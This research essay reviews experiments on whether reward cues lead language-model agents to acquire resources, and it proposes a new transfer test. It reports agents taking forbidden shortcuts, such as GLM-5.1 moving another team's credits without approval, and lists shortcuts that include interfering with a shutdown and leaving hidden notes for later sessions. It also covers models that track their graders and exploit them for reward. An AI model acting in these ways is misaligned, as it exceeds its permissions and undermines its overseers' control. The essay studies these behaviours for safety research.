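Unlike maze-solving networks, language-model agents can read instructions, run programs and control real budgets and passwords, so the worry about gathering resources is mainly about them. To show that reward cues drive such an agent to acquire resources, researchers would need evidence that task-irrelevant cues can change its choices, that it sometimes takes resources nobody asked it to take, and that a cue's history of reward causes it to take them. Most experiments address only one of these points.

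### Cues that change choices

Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, gave language models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. Each kind of prize is worth a stated number of points, but the player has to pay to see how many of each kind a basket holds. The researchers added nudges, which are changes in how the options appear that leave every option available. One nudge made a basket the default, another suggested a basket, and a third reduced the charge for some of the information. The models responded to the nudges far more than people did, which sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their scores.

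*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives figures for eight models that are now old. People chose the default basket 51% of the time when it wasn't marked as the default and 88% when it was. When it was marked, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it essentially every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about as often as people did. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%.

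The default was always the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it was sensible, and doing so raised GPT-4o Mini's average score from 143 points to 180. The early suggestions were less helpful because the game picked a basket at random and revealed its largest number. Without suggestions, GPT-4o and people both averaged about 171 points. With them, people averaged 172 and no model averaged more than 159.

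Cherep and colleagues found that newer models that reason at length before answering can be as resistant to nudges as people are, but only in some set-ups and with a lot of computing. Telling models to think step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not reliably help. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents operating graphical interfaces are also susceptible to nudges, across several families of models. It suggests that agents, like people, use social information as a shortcut for judging what is appropriate or accurate.

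The grid task in which a useless key distracted a language model is more relevant to the argument about resources. In a second version, Arghal and colleagues gave the model two equally short routes to its goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. We would expect about 50% if it had no preference between the routes, but the researchers do not report how often it took the same route when there was no key. The instructions also explained keys and doors, so the model might reasonably have guessed that the key had a purpose.

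None of these experiments shows where the sensitivity comes from. Cherep and colleagues suspect that models learn to go along with suggestions when developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. If so, a history of reward would be partly responsible. But the researchers did not vary the models' training, so the models might equally have picked up the tendency from ordinary text, in which a default or suggestion is often worth following.

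### Taking resources nobody offered

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether agents break rules to gain or keep useful things. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks in a simulated computer system. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut the agent could find for itself. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short. The agent could reduce the service's use and ask for more money, or move credits from another team without approval.

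A second shortcut was to get computing time through an account with higher privileges, and a third was to move money into a restricted reserve so that an audit would pass. The other four were to override maintenance controls, disable cost controls, interfere with a planned shutdown and leave hidden notes for future sessions.

The researchers ran every task under eight conditions, three times per model, which gave 210 runs per condition. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

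| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, but with a vague rule | 14 | 6.7% |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical, with existential language added | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
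| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect. Most agents that took the shortcut had tried the official route first, and most had opened the rules document. In one such run, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and moved them from another team, noting that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

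The condition with a useless shortcut is the most informative about whether cues trigger acquisition. The credits or the privileged account were still there and the agent had permission to use them, but they would not help with the task. Agents used them once in 210 runs, compared with 17 times when the shortcut was useful. If seeing a resource were enough to trigger acquisition, removing its usefulness should have made much less difference. The pattern fits an agent that takes resources when it needs them to finish a job.

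A weak trigger could still exist, because one case in 210 is compatible with a true rate of 2%, the rate in the earlier example of an agent that slowly accumulates keys. The agents also had no known history of reward with these credits and accounts, so we cannot tell whether the resources were reward cues for them.

The results vary greatly between models and tasks. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Three tasks accounted for 73 cases, and of these only the cloud-budget task involved taking a resource from someone else. In a follow-up with the Gemini models and those three tasks, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck each reduced this to four runs. An agent that stops taking credits once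 it can report a problem seems to have wanted a way out of the task more than the credits.

### What reward in training changes

Højmark's experiment with broken promises comes closer to the effects of reward, because it compared versions of one model from different points in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define a measure called the grader gap, which compares the two copies of a model that read opposite documents. For any behaviour the grader might favour:

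grader gap = rate when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it − rate when the two preferences are reversed

For the broken promises, the gap grew from 16 percentage points (40% versus 24%) in the early version to 78 points (87% versus 9%) in the late one.

The gap also tended to grow for a harmless choice between two ways of writing a repeated operation in Python. A similar gap between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero.

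They checked the measure on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on their tests. This training raised one model's grader gap from 33 to 86 points but changed another's much less. These results matched Redwood's view of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

A mention of a grader can also change behaviour without any invented documents. In one example, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, and stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. If the word "grader" were a reward cue that simply energized behaviour, it should have much the same effect whatever the grader rewards. With the invented documents, the effect depended on what the grader rewarded.

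Reward-seeking may not grow in every model. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) describes trying the method on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this result does not show which part of o3's training mattered.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on several training set-ups. Researchers could in principle use it to find out what makes both reactions to cues and reward-seeking more common.

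Only one of the experiments described here changed how often a cue accompanied success in training. Soubki and colleagues varied how often a hint gave the right answer, and models trained with useful hints later followed wrong ones. They also simulated a learner with 16 possible answers to each of 512 questions. Some answers had an extra trait that did not affect the reward but was more common among either good or bad answers. The trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones. If no answer had the trait, training could not spread it, so an agent that never saves an access key in training cannot learn the habit from reward alone.

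| Study | What the researchers varied | Measured unneeded acquisition? | Varied a cue's history of reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherep and colleagues | Defaults, suggestions and the cost of information | No | No |
| Arghal and colleagues | Whether the grid contained a useless key | Yes | No |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Rules, stakes and whether a shortcut was useful | Yes | No |
| Højmark and colleagues | Beliefs about graders, and the amount of training | No | No |
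| Soubki and colleagues | How often a hint was right in training | No | Yes |

Even the experiment with hints was not Pavlovian, because the model earned its reward by giving the answer the hint suggested. The experiment measured answers to arithmetic questions and gave the model nothing to acquire. The evidence that cues affect agents therefore comes from different experiments than the evidence that agents sometimes take resources, and neither set shows that cues associated with reward cause agents to take them.

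### Looking for expected reward inside a model

In rats, researchers can measure the dopamine that a cue triggers. A cue-driven language model would presumably need a counterpart to this dopamine, some internal activity that changes when a marker appears because reward usually follows the marker. Researchers could look for this activity with a probe, a simple program that learns to read a particular quantity from a network's activity. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map of the grid from their language model, including the positions of the model and its goal. After the model had reasoned about its move, its activity contained less information about the general layout and more about what to do next.

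Developers have found signals more closely related to reward. Højmark and colleagues cite the system cards, or safety reports, for two Anthropic models. A monitor that reads internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this could affect its behavior.

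Being aware of a grader is different from expecting a good grade. Even a probe that predicted the grade would be hard to interpret. For example, reward on a mathematics problem depends on getting the right answer, so a signal that predicts reward may only reflect the model's confidence in its answer. Researchers could separate expected reward from confidence by using a marker that means any answer will earn full marks. Expected reward should rise when the marker appears, but confidence should not.

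The researchers would then need to change the signal directly and see what the model does, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese signal in their maze network. If raising the signal made the model request more computing power on an unrelated task, the signal would be influencing resource seeking as well as recording a forecast. If the model only became more likely to predict a high score when asked, the signal would be affecting its predictions without driving it to seek resources, a little like a full rat that still visits the food tray during a cue but no longer presses the lever.

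### A transfer test for agents

A version of the three-phase transfer experiment could directly test whether reward cues drive language-model agents to seek resources. The resource would be credits for computing time, and the cues would be meaningless reference codes at the top of each task, such as "K7".

**Learning about the codes.** The agent does short tasks, such as summarising a note. One code, the computing marker, always comes before a free grant of computing credits, and another, the storage marker, always comes before a free grant of storage credits. A third code is unpaired. Grants follow it half the time, as they do tasks with no code, so it does not predict a grant. Each grant adds 1 to the agent's reward whatever the agent does, and the agent cannot request credits.

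**Learning to acquire.** The agent no longer sees the codes. It now processes data and has a tool for requesting the extra computing credits that some tasks need. Training stops while the agent still requests credits on only some tasks, so that a marker could raise or lower the request rate.

In the test, the experimenters switch off learning and give the agent new data tasks, some with one of the codes and some without. If it requests credits, it gets a message that the request is pending. It sees no grants or scores, and its memory starts empty on every task, so it cannot learn from one task to the next. In half of the tasks, the experimenters tell the agent in its instructions that extra computing cannot help and that unused credits expire when the task ends. This makes the resource useless, as devaluation does in animal experiments.

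Comparing the storage marker with the unpaired marker measures general transfer, because the request tool never provides storage. Comparing the computing marker with the storage marker measures specific transfer. If the agent requests credits on 30% of tasks with the unpaired marker, 36% with the storage marker and 45% with the computing marker, general transfer is 6 percentage points and specific transfer is a further 9.

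The unpaired marker is essential because language models respond to labels and suggestions without any special training. An agent might request more credits because an official-looking code makes a task seem important. The code used for each role should also vary between agents, in case "K7" already means something to the model.

The experimenters could also test for sign-tracking by putting the codes on files unrelated to the task. An agent attracted to the computing marker itself should open a file with that marker more often than a file with the unpaired code, even after finding that the file with the marker is empty.

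### What the theories predict

The table gives the predicted number of requests compared with the unpaired marker.

| Explanation | Computing marker | Storage marker | When computing credits are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general drive for reward | More | More | Both markers still increase requests |
| A link to one resource, regardless of its worth | More | No change | The computing marker still increases requests |
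| The marker seems to show that requests will succeed | More | No change | No effect |
| The agent expects a free grant | Fewer | No change | No effect |
| A habit of requesting credits | No change | No change | Requests continue whatever the code |

The fourth row describes an agent that learned the first phase correctly and plans sensibly. If free credits are coming, it has less reason to request any. Rats behaved somewhat like this when a cue for nine pellets made them press less, because they were waiting at the food tray. A fall in requests would show that the agent had learned about the marker, but would count against the idea that the marker drives acquisition.

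The third row is the hardest to distinguish from a true cue effect while credits are useful. People in transfer experiments often take a cue as a hint about what they can get, and a language model is at least as likely to do so. The experimenters could therefore run an extra version in which they tell the model that the codes are unrelated to whether requests succeed. If the computing marker still increased requests, even when credits were useless, a hint would be a poor explanation.

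An agent that reasons about its grader is hard to place in the table, because its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader wants. It might decide that a code associated with high reward marks tasks where the grader likes agents to have plenty of resources. Højmark's method could test for this. After the first two phases, the experimenters would make two copies of the agent and give each a different set of invented documents. The first copy's documents would describe a grader that rewards thrift, and the second's a grader that rewards large reserves. If the agent is seeking reward, the first copy should request fewer credits than the second. If it is reacting to the code's past association with reward, both copies should request similar amounts.

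This could also test the idea in *Physics of RL* that varied training favours reasoning about reward. The experimenters could train some agents on one kind of data task and others on many kinds. If the idea is right, the agents with more varied training should respond more to the documents about the grader, but not necessarily more to the codes.

Agents are easy to test many times, so the experiment could detect fairly small effects. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in requests from 20% to 25%, it would need about 1,100 tasks per marker. But thousands of tasks with one agent would only show what that agent does. Because training is partly random, the experimenters would need to train many agents separately and count each as one subject, as they would an animal.

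### Why the test might find nothing

With the most common ways of training language models to reason, the likeliest result is that the markers have no effect. Many developers use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, one of the methods that compare several attempts at the same task. *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a university lecture, gives the formula that decides how strongly training encourages each attempt:

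A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Programs add a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero. In the first phase of the transfer test, every attempt at a task earns the same free grant, so every A is 0 and the grant does not change the agent's behaviour.

GRPO also has no critic, so nothing in this phase trains the model to predict the grant. The agent would learn nothing about the markers, like a rat that had never noticed the lever. If the computing marker then had no effect in the test, that result would not show whether language models are open to transfer.

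Dividing by σ can also cause the opposite mistake. Suppose four attempts all earn the grant, but two of them lose 0.01 for being too long. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99, so μ is 0.995 and σ is 0.005. The short attempts get an A of +1 and the long ones get −1, the same values as if the long attempts had failed completely. A tiny penalty can therefore teach the agent to act differently when it sees the marker. To prevent this, the experimenters would have to make the reward in the first phase exactly independent of everything the agent does.

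To give transfer a fair chance, researchers could run the first phase in two more ways. They could train the model to predict the text of each transcript, including the message announcing the grant, which would teach it what the codes mean the way it learned language. They could also use an actor-critic whose critic shares layers with the part that chooses actions. The critic would have to learn that the computing marker predicts reward, and the shared layers could carry some of that learning into the agent's behaviour.

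Before the main test, the experimenters should check that the agent has learned the difference between the codes. They could ask a copy of it whether a grant will follow each code, or read the critic's prediction. If the agent expects a grant after the computing marker but does not request credits more often when it appears, a failure to learn the codes cannot explain the absence of transfer. The experimenters should also train some agents with a code that signals when requests will succeed, much like Soubki's useful hints. If even that code did not change how often the agents made requests, the test would be too insensitive to detect a subtler effect.

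Results from the actor-critic version would need particular care, because shared layers can push behaviour in either direction. If the computing marker raised requests by ten points in half of the agents and lowered them by ten points in the other half, the average effect would be zero even though the marker had affected every agent. A second unpaired code would help detect such effects. Because neither unpaired code predicts anything, the difference in requests between them should vary across agents only by chance. If the marker matters, the difference between it and an unpaired code should vary more than that.
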